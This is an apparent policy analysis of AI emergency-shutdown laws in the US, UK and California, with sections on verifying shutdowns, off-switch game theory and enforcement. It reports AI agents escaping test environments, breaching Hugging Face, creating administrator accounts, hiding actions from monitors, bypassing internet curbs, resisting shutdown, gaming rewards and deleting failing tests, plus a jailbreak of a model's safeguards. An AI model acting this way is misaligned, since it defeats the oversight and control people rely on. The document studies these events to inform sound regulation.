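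Whoever decides whether to order a shutdown needs information, and the company holds most of it. The House bill gives the Secretary subpoena powers and requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is a long deadline for an emergency power. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. If OpenAI's models were loose for four days, as Lieu claimed, a company could have waited more than a week after such an episode ended and still reported it on time. The Secretary may act on information from other sources, such as a victim, but will often depend on the developer to volunteer it. A power to order shutdowns would work better if companies had to send a short first notice within hours and a full report later.

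The decision also affects people in other countries, who have no say in it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, raised Britain's dependence on foreign technology in the Commons debate of 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). She pointed to the American decision that had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5. The House bill would give such decisions a clearer legal basis, but it would not require the Secretary to consult or warn an allied government whose hospitals or banks use the model.

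### What has to happen first

Before issuing an order under the House bill, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside red-teaming or other structured testing. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws. Any of these would count as an incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
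- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of a loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

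Only the provision on deaths and damage requires any harm. Its thresholds would be hard to apply quickly, since adding up $100 million of losses can take weeks and people will dispute whether the AI system caused them. An official facing a fast-moving incident would more likely rely on the provisions on concealment or loss of control, which have no numerical threshold.

That lack of a minimum makes the bill broader than it looks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied what it calls "cheating", in which a model pursues something outside its task or breaks the task's rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises the institute's finding that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work appears finished has arguably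 pursued a goal its operator did not intend, and if it hid the deletion from a monitor, it has also concealed an action. Read literally, the bill would require the company to report this to the government and would give the Secretary grounds for an order. The requirement that any action be proportionate should prevent a shutdown over a deleted test, but that would depend on the Secretary's judgement. Adding "and creates a serious risk of death or major damage" to the behavioural triggers would remove most of the problem.

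The bill is narrower than its supporters suggest, because the power to issue orders depends on an incident that "has occurred". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced that the bill would allow orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk". The words "credible risk" appear only in a separate passage, about the tools that the Secretary should consider requiring companies to maintain.

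The difference matters for the two events that Lieu's office says the bill addresses. According to Roll Call, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The method got the model to identify security weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them. This was evidence of a danger, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had reported deaths or damage. The Secretary would therefore have struggled to classify the discovery as a covered incident.

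OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is a closer case. The bill exempts testing, but its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. A Secretary could say that the models' actions on Hugging Face's servers were no longer testing. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running, and that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the bill predates even Hugging Face's own disclosure of the intrusion, so the drafters are very unlikely to have had this case in mind. A revised exemption could cover conduct only while it stays inside the test environment.

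The British clause let the minister act before a catastrophe occurred, but only with reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something had compromised a relevant network or information system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". The clause defined that as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

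Sobel's clause also covered compromises by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", which would include a criminal directing a model to attack a power company. But it applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it would not have covered an unreleased prototype that escaped from a laboratory, like the one in OpenAI's breach.

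California's announcement uses the word "emergency" but leaves legislators to define it. In his September executive order, Newsom had asked how to make sure that dangerous models could be shut down "before causing more harm", which suggests a model that has already caused some. The ballot initiative would have set an earlier trigger, "imminent catastrophic harm". The announcement also cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments, so copying the House bill's exemption for testing would exclude the events that prompted the report.

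### How severe the order may be

An order under the House bill must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It may require the company to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. Companies would have to maintain the ability to do all four.

The posted draft does less to require milder measures than press accounts suggest. Anadolu Agency reported that companies would have to be able to reduce a system's computing power and disable individual capabilities. Under the draft, the Secretary only has to consider requiring these when writing the rules, along with slowing the system's responses and moving dependent services to a backup. If the rules left them out, the Secretary could still order a company to slow its model down, but the company might be unable to do so. The realistic choice would then be between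 suspending service for some users and stopping it for everyone. A legislature that wants a graduated response should include the intermediate steps in the list of required capabilities.

Proportionality is also a looser limit than a rule requiring the least restrictive means. A full shutdown might well be proportionate to an incident that killed ten people, but a least-restrictive-means rule would forbid it if suspending one customer's account would have ended the danger. The stricter rule may delay the response by hours, because the official has to show that nothing milder would work. One compromise would let the official order a full shutdown at once but require a move to the mildest sufficient measure within a few days.

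The power over accounts has received too little attention. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the company's terms of service. An order requires a covered incident, but the bill does not clearly limit suspensions to accounts connected with that incident. Critics who worry about government control of speech have more reason to object to this power than to the power to shut down a whole model, which would be too costly and conspicuous to use against a few speakers.

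Sobel's clause let the minister order the shutdown of an AI system or an entire data centre, but not throttling. A data centre may serve thousands of customers unconnected to the emergency, possibly including hospitals. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that stopping everything to deal with one misbehaving agent can do more damage than the incident. He would prefer organisations to know which credentials and network paths each agent can use, so that they can revoke one system's access without affecting the rest. This is good practice and would make most shutdowns unnecessary, but it does not help when the organisation has failed to do it or when nobody can tell which agent is responsible.

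### Who carries out the order

Under the House bill, the company carries out the shutdown itself, and officials get no access to its servers. As soon as practicable after an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did), notify operators and users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

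The duty to preserve weights prevents a company from destroying evidence and makes a shutdown reversible, but it also means a dangerous model remains in the company's storage. If the danger is that the model might copy itself or be stolen, a drafter should require the company to isolate the weights as well as keep them.

The British clause made the operator of the data centre, who may have no connection with the developer, responsible for carrying out a shutdown. This is useful if the developer is abroad, uncooperative or unknown. Regulations would have had to require operators to install the necessary equipment, keep secure communication channels for the minister's use and hold regular emergency exercises. Ignoring these requirements would have been an offence. The regulations could also have let the minister close premises or turn systems off directly if the minister reasonably believed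 that an operator had committed such an offence or might be about to.

The secure channels guard against a danger that the House bill does not address. Anyone who can impersonate the Secretary or break into the shutdown mechanism can turn off a major AI service. In the same June debate, MPs worried about hostile kill switches in imported equipment. One said Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses bought from China could be disabled this way, and Onwurah warned that a similar attack through connected devices would be devastating across several sectors. A shutdown mandate deliberately creates the same kind of mechanism. Companies therefore need a way to authenticate an order that works even while their ordinary networks are under attack.

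Under the California report's recommendations, developers would act first, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their own models. Newsom's administration is therefore recommending a shutdown capability like the one in SB 1047, which he vetoed citing other reasons, along with a power to order shutdowns that SB 1047 lacked.

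### How an order ends

The House bill has no clause on lifting an order. An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to review it or say what the company must fix. A company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but only within 48 hours of the order, and it must comply in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. After that, the company can go to court.

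A company can argue within 48 hours that the Secretary made a mistake, but it usually can't repair a model that quickly. If it fixed the fault in the third week, it would have no formal way to ask for permission to restart. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order voluntarily, as Commerce did with the Fable 5 controls after less than three weeks, but would not have to answer the company. An order that lapses after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding would solve this. It would also require the evidence to be reviewed after the initial alarm had passed.

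The bill requires the Secretary to report to Congress on the incident, the order and the company, but it sets no deadline. Sobel's clause gave the minister seven days to explain a shutdown to Parliament and required all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. It also required an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence before a data centre could reopen, but it did not say when a single AI system could restart if the minister had shut down only that system and left the data centre running.

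Legislators who take up California's recommendation will need to write their own rules for rescinding an order and reviewing it afterwards. The review should cover both whether the evidence justified the order and whether the shutdown worked, since officials can decide well and still order a shutdown that proves unnecessary, or decide badly without doing any damage.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | British new clause | California's recommendation, as announced |
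|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | A Secretary of State, if regulations grant the power | "The state" |
| What triggers an order | A covered incident that has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a network and that catastrophe may follow | An emergency |
| How severe | Proportionate action, from suspending accounts to full shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a data centre | Immediate shutdown |
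| Who carries it out | The company | The data centre's operator, with powers for the minister to step in | The company, using its own verified protocol |
| How it ends | No expiry, with 48 hours to seek reconsideration | Incident report and preventive measures before a data centre reopens | For legislators to decide |

### Why the British clause failed

Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that Britain could not "pull the plug" if faced with a dangerous AI cyberattack or a takeover of its data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposal, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on it with him. Eleven other MPs, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members, sponsored the clause. The Commons debated it on 16 June as New Clause 12, grouped with many others on subjects from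 food retail to election registers.

The clause evidently did not get into the bill, because peers were asking for the same thing in September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had asked the House of Lords for emergency powers, including the power to shut down data centres, and called them a "vital safety net". The government rejected his amendment. According to TechRadar, its reasons were that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

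This reasoning is partly right. Shutting a data centre in Britain does not affect a model that runs in Virginia and serves British users over the internet, and many of the most capable models run abroad. But the government's point about building models elsewhere is an argument against a ban. An emergency power has the narrower purpose of interrupting an attack already under way from machines that the government can reach. It would have been useful in fewer emergencies than its supporters implied, and ministers could have said so without dismissing the idea altogether.

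The government then chose to gather information. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October intended to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed rules would follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause from the same month that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections could supply much of the evidence needed for a shutdown order, but without the power to issue one, officials who find something alarming can only try to persuade the company to act. Sobel has meanwhile moved to a much stronger proposal, a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence.

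### Waiting for harm or acting on a warning

Officials have better evidence if the law lets them order a shutdown only after harm has occurred. Ten deaths are easier to prove than an intention, and the company can hardly deny that something is wrong. This requirement also limits abuse, because an official cannot invent a disaster as easily as a risk. The drawback is that the harm has to happen first. A system that spreads across other people's computers also becomes harder to stop with each hour, so by the time the damage reaches $100 million, a shutdown at the developer may achieve little.

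Acting on warnings avoids that delay but produces false alarms, and often no one can tell afterwards which alarms were false. For example, no catastrophe followed the Fable 5 restrictions, which could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the restrictions worked.

A simple calculation helps to show how strong a warning needs to be. An official who wants to minimise expected losses should order a shutdown if

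probability of catastrophe × effectiveness of the shutdown × harm > cost of the outage

where effectiveness is the share of the harm that the shutdown would prevent. Suppose the catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm, a shutdown would prevent 80% of it, and the outage would cost the company and its customers $200 million. These figures are invented for illustration. The shutdown would save $8 billion if the catastrophe were really coming, so it breaks even at a probability of $200 million divided by $8 billion, or 2.5%. If the outage cost ten times as much, because banks and hospitals had come to depend on the model, the break-even probability would be 25%.

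At the lower cost, an official who is 95% sure that nothing terrible will happen should still order the shutdown. Most people would find that decision hard to make and harder to defend afterwards. The higher cost shows why the power to order a shutdown may become less useful over time. As more of the economy runs on a few models, officials will need much better evidence to justify turning one off. Backups that keep essential services going during an outage reduce inconvenience and also lower the amount of proof an official needs.

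The calculation also shows how many false alarms a sensible policy would accept. Suppose a real emergency occurs in one week out of every 1,000, and a monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 1% of ordinary weeks. Over 100,000 weeks there would be 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 8%. If an outage costs $200 million, that is well above the 2.5% threshold, and the official should act on every alarm even though about eleven in twelve will be false. If it costs $2 billion, 8% is well below the 25% threshold, and the official should look for more evidence first. A legislature that punishes every false alarm would discourage the shutdowns it presumably wants in the $200 million case. But false alarms can also do damage that the formula leaves out, since companies that have been through several will be slower to believe the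 next order.

Suppose the official can also throttle the model, which costs $20 million and prevents 30% of the harm. Throttling is worthwhile once the probability passes about 0.7%. Moving from throttling to a full shutdown costs another $180 million and prevents a further $5 billion of harm, which is worthwhile only above 3.6%. Having the milder option therefore lets the official act at a lower probability and raises the threshold for a full shutdown from 2.5% to 3.6%, which is a good argument for making the House bill's intermediate steps compulsory.

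Delay reduces a shutdown's effectiveness, meaning the share of the harm it can prevent. If the official waits until the catastrophe is certain and a shutdown can then prevent only 10% of the harm, the order is still justified, because it saves $1 billion at a cost of $200 million. But acting early would have saved $8 billion. A statute that requires harm to have occurred can therefore lead to a system in which nearly every order is justified but comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

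The formula should not go into a statute. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of catastrophe from a 5% chance on the first day of an incident, and a rule that depended on the difference would encourage lawsuits over invented numbers. The formula also puts a monetary value on deaths and ignores who bears the cost of an outage. The official who orders a shutdown bears almost none of that cost but would take much of the blame for a disaster, which may encourage unnecessary orders. Sobel's clause would have let the High Court award compensation in some cases, shifting part of the cost to the government.

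A legislature can sort the evidence into levels and attach a permitted response to each. A credible report of a dangerous flaw might justify a demand for information and a short period of throttling, while a system that is actively resisting its operator might justify an immediate stop. Officials would still have to guess how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. They could know in advance how well a shutdown would work only if the developer had practised one.

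## Checking whether an AI system can be stopped in practice

A developer can certify that it can stop its system without knowing whether a shutdown would work. SB 1047 prescribed no test, and under the AI Kill Switch Act, CISA checks only after a shutdown order, when a system that failed to stop would already be doing harm. To find out earlier, a developer or an inspector has to go through the shutdown step by step and check where it fails. The most detailed public account of a real shutdown covers OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach.

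### Noticing the problem and listing what is running

Someone has to notice a problem before they can shut a system down. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, its agents were tampering with an internal software store from 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July about odd activity on its own research systems, and staff found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day. The usual signs of late detection are a gap like this between the first harmful act and the first alert, or learning of the harm from the victim.

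OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, have both described gaps in their monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has also said that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in this year's incidents. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*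 (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

An alert also has to lead to a decision. Under a rule OpenAI set in August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert about it is false. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left people unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which cites OpenAI's report. The rule and an automatic stop were both in place by then, so an inspector who had read only the documents would have been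 satisfied.

The next step is to list every instance, meaning each separate copy of the model running on a machine. Customer-facing servers are easy to count. Test servers, half-forgotten experiments and checkpoints (versions saved during training) are harder. If the list is incomplete, the missing instances turn up after someone has announced that everything is off. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every workload using the family of models behind the breach was down. Two days later it stopped all training and inference related to the model at issue and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. The checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why OpenAI had missed it.

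### Stopping the work and withdrawing access

Refusing new requests is the easiest step. Anthropic did this worldwide within a day in June, when it received the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5. Some users may still reach the system another way, such as through an old programming interface or a reseller with its own connection. Usage records and bills that keep growing after the cut-off would reveal this.

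Jobs already running need separate treatment because an agent can work for hours without a new request. Data-centre software often restarts a job that stops, treating it as a crash, so the count of running instances falls and then climbs again. Killing a job abruptly also causes damage if the agent was halfway through changing a payment system or a power company's settings, so operators need a way to bring such work to a safe stop. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, as Futurism reported of OpenAI's older o1 model, so the means of stopping a system should work even if the system interferes.

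The developer must then revoke the accounts and keys that agents were using, including any they made for themselves. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, closed six software containers and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as a message board. Stopping the model that caused the breach would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running a different model had found key material and code the earlier agents left behind and used them to give themselves administrator access again. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds, whether or not the model was still running. A login or network connection that nobody can account for is a sign that the revocation is incomplete.

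If partner clouds run copies of the system, each partner has to carry out the same steps. A partner may have nobody on duty with authority to act, or may want its lawyers to review the order first. The developer can measure the delay between its message and the partner's confirmation in a drill, before any emergency. Services that people depend on have to move to a fallback before or during these steps, because moving them afterwards would cause an outage.

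Responders also have to keep the weights and logs while they clean up, but cleaning up can destroy them. OpenAI reinstalled the compromised machines that it knew of, which is good security but erases anything on them that has not been copied. Without the logs, investigators cannot reconstruct what happened and may not be able to justify a restart. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. Older checkpoints also let a developer go back to a version from before a fault. Anthropic did this in February, when it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards.

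Finally, someone has to confirm that nothing is still running. Sources that the shutdown procedure does not use, such as power consumption, network traffic and cloud bills, provide better evidence than the system that sent the stop commands. Relying on that system would be a common mistake, because its records show only that it sent the commands. The evidence is stronger still if the people reviewing it did not carry out the shutdown.

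### Why a system might accept being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot wants what the human wants but is unsure whether a planned action would help. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let the human decide. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot lets the human decide, a rational human who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so this option is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch working, because a human pressing it is evidence that the action is bad.

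The result weakens when the human makes mistakes, a case that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting in this example is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better by going ahead once *e* passes 40%. With these payoffs, the robot gains by waiting only while the human's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. The threshold is therefore 5% for a robot that is 95% sure its action is good, and a robot with no doubts never gains by waiting. The argument also assumes that the machine aims at the human's good, which developers cannot yet guarantee for a trained model. The argument is a reason designers might want systems to be uncertain about their goals, but an inspector cannot count it as a safeguard.

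### Ten instances out of ten thousand

Suppose a developer has 10,000 instances running at four cloud providers, and its shutdown procedure stops 99.9% of them, leaving ten running. If each instance had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing to run, the chance of stopping them all at the first attempt would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. Ten remaining instances hardly matter if the system is a chatbot that gives bad advice, but if it is an agent that holds working credentials and might copy itself, one could be enough to start the problem again.

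The ten probably kept running for the same reason. For example, they may all be on a test cluster that the stop command cannot reach, in which case sending it again will not stop them. If they had instead kept running by chance, a second attempt would stop nearly all of them.

An incomplete inventory of running instances is a larger risk than an imperfect shutdown procedure. If the inventory omits 200 of the 10,000 instances, a procedure that stops 99.9% of the 9,800 listed leaves about 210 running. Raising the procedure's reliability to 99.99% would stop about nine more, while completing the inventory would stop about 200 more. However, a company would find it easier to show a visiting official that the procedure works than that the inventory is complete.

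Drills can show how complete the inventory is. An inspector could have 20 harmless test instances started across the company's systems without telling the shutdown team, then ask the team to find everything that is running. If the team finds 18 of the 20, the inventory covers roughly 90% of what is running, and a list of 10,000 instances suggests a true total of about 11,100. This estimate is crude because the sample is small and the forgotten instances may be in more unusual places than the planted ones, but it is better evidence than a signed statement. The drill should also record how long it took to stop 99% of instances, how long it took to stop the last one, and whether the service came back properly. A full drill would cut off customers, so most drills would have to cover one region or one provider at a time and would not test whether all four providers can act on the same night.

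A shutdown drill tests the machinery and the people better than it tests the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that models have more often been able to distinguish tests from real use. A model that stops during a drill may have detected the drill, and might not stop in real use.

Few firms that use AI agents seem to have tested whether they can shut them down. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The figure comes from a vendor and covers customers' own agents, so it is weak evidence about the large developers, but customers will have to do some of the work of stopping agents in a shutdown.

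### Who holds the copies

A model that only its developer runs is the easiest to stop, since the company owns or rents every machine and can send its own staff to check them. The prototype in the July breach was such a model, used by only a small number of OpenAI's personnel for internal research. Even so, nine days passed between the discovery of its likely role in the breach and the shutdown of the last known checkpoint in its family. OpenAI had stopped the evaluation much sooner, and the last checkpoint may have been doing nothing harmful. Still, if the easiest case takes nine days, officials should doubt a company's promise to stop a widely sold model within an hour.

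When partners host the model, the developer's ability to stop it depends on contracts and engineering. A technical control is more dependable than a contractual promise. For example, the partner's copy could require a new authorisation from the developer every few hours and stop if none arrives. This would work even if nobody at the partner responded, but a fault in the developer's authorisation server would accidentally cut off hospitals and banks that rely on the model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava says some corporate customers already want kill-switch clauses in their contracts with AI vendors, because the systems run on someone else's machines and customers can't shut them down themselves.

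Once other people have downloaded or stolen a model's weights, the developer cannot shut down those copies, so SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to models the developer controls. Authorities can ask hosting sites to take down the files and cloud companies to stop customers from running them. This will slow the spread and make large-scale use harder, but authorities can do little about copies on private machines. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and physical networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". The only reliable time to act against private copies is before the weights are released or stolen.

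### How much time stopping a closed model buys

Downloadable models also limit what shutting down a closed model can achieve, because they eventually match its ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on its combined index of benchmarks and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, still below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

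Shutting down a leading closed model on the day of its release would keep its abilities out of general circulation for roughly four months. After three months on sale, the model has only about one month of its lead left, and shutting it down after six months would hold back very little, on average.

This inference is incomplete. An average across many benchmarks may not reflect the one ability that worries an official. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in October at six to seven months. Epoch also thinks its May estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. On the other hand, a rival company may be selling an equally capable closed model, in which case the capability would still be available after one of them was stopped. After the July breach, OpenAI warned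 that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

The lag matters most when the danger is that people will misuse an ability. If the danger is that one particular model is out of control, stopping it is worthwhile even if an open model with the same test scores comes out the next day, because the open model does not necessarily have the same fault.

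### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work several times this year without being ordered to. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the company's evaluations had not caught. The larger pauses came after the summer's security incidents and mostly concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward and often practises with real tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the restart date for the company's biggest run.

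| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A restricted route for running code returned "fairly quickly", and other work resumed case by case | Frontier-model inference without such tools |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and work on customer products |
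| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Announced on 25 September, with training resumed on 1 October | On the wording, less capable models and inference without tools |
| Anthropic, August | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | "Briefly" for internal ones, longer for external ones, and both running again by 31 August | Other evaluations, on the wording |
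| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Lower-risk environments, on the wording |

The pauses show that a developer can stop chosen research quickly and accept the consequences. They are much weaker evidence that it could carry out a full shutdown, because none of the statements describes switching off a public service. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was still working on its customer products while its largest training runs were on hold. A headline that a company has paused training can therefore describe anything from one run to nearly all of them, and legislators who hear that the industry has shown it can stop should ask which activities it stopped.

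Restarting took longer than stopping. OpenAI went through its research workloads one at a time, and a significant number of those involving its Astra model were still waiting on 18 August. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after the largest one had resumed. At Anthropic, some environments needed a manual review and others needed a new version of the software that monitors for escapes. A statute that treats a system as either on or off would fit this process badly, because an order needs to be able to end in stages, with the safest uses returning first.

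The companies also set their own conditions for restarting and decided when they had met them. In September OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Monitoring after a restart is also expensive, adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, by OpenAI's estimate. That figure gives drafters some idea of what a serious capability duty would cost a developer before anyone orders a shutdown.

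### Services that depend on the model

Switching off a useful model hurts the organisations that rely on it. A hospital might use one to summarise patient notes, a water company to schedule repairs, and an insurer to sort claims. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt such work overnight. These are expectations, and there is little public evidence so far on how hospitals or utilities cope when they lose access to a frontier model.

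Many organisations may not know that they depend on an AI model. Bhargava points out that large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on an AI feature in software they already use. A hospital's records system, for example, might come from a vendor that rents a model through a cloud company. A notice from the model's developer would then have to pass through both businesses before it reached the hospital. ITPro's experts recommend that firms list the models in their important processes, along with the providers, data and systems connected to them. Customers therefore need an inventory as much as developers do. Smaller firms are more likely to rely on the same few models and less able to pay for an alternative.

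The obvious fallbacks for a stopped AI system each have a weakness. An earlier version of the same model is quick to install but may share the fault that caused the shutdown. A rival's model avoids that problem, but it may respond differently to the same instructions, and the stopped provider's other customers will be switching to it too. If the stopped provider had been handling half of all demand, the others would have to double their output at once. Manual work is the most independent fallback, but the ability to do it declines as staff forget how or leave. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted nearly three weeks, so a plan that covers only an afternoon is too short.

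A law that lets officials order a shutdown should therefore impose duties on others besides the developer. It could require the developer to keep a contact list of critical customers and warn them as it stops the service, through a channel that does not run on the model. It could require vendors to tell hospitals and utilities which models their products use. Hospitals and utilities would have to keep a fallback and rehearse using it, and the regulators who already supervise them are better placed to check this than an AI agency. If replacement capacity is scarce, hospitals and utilities should get it before less critical users, such as marketing departments. Some of this will cost public money, particularly in hospitals, and a bill that provides none will probably produce written plans that are not put into practice.

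## Enforcing a shutdown requirement in law

An authority enforcing a shutdown mandate has to find out whether a company can stop its system, and later whether the company did so when ordered. The company knows both answers and may have reason to hide them.

### Proof before an emergency

The AI Kill Switch Act would direct CISA to write a rule within 90 days of enactment requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives draft does not specify any drill, test or audit that a company must pass before an emergency. CISA would also publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these are not due until 180 days after enactment, so they could arrive three months after the binding rule.

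CISA could use its subpoena and general investigative powers to ask for records of past drills, but it is less certain that it could order a drill. A company would argue that a duty to "maintain a technical capability" does not require it to demonstrate one, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Adding one sentence that requires an annual drill would resolve the question.

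The Fourth Amendment also limits inspectors' access to data centres. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away, although they can get one more easily than the police can. The Court exempts closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. A bill should therefore include a fast warrant procedure for when an owner refuses entry.

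California's November proposal relies on outside auditors. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent bodies would periodically test the shutdown procedures and check that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Companies would have to plan the procedures with their cloud providers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would license the auditors, who would have to give regulators unredacted findings. Newsom recently signed two bills that lay some of the groundwork, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*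 (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on it. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. That would remove the commercial pressure, but few people can test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to.

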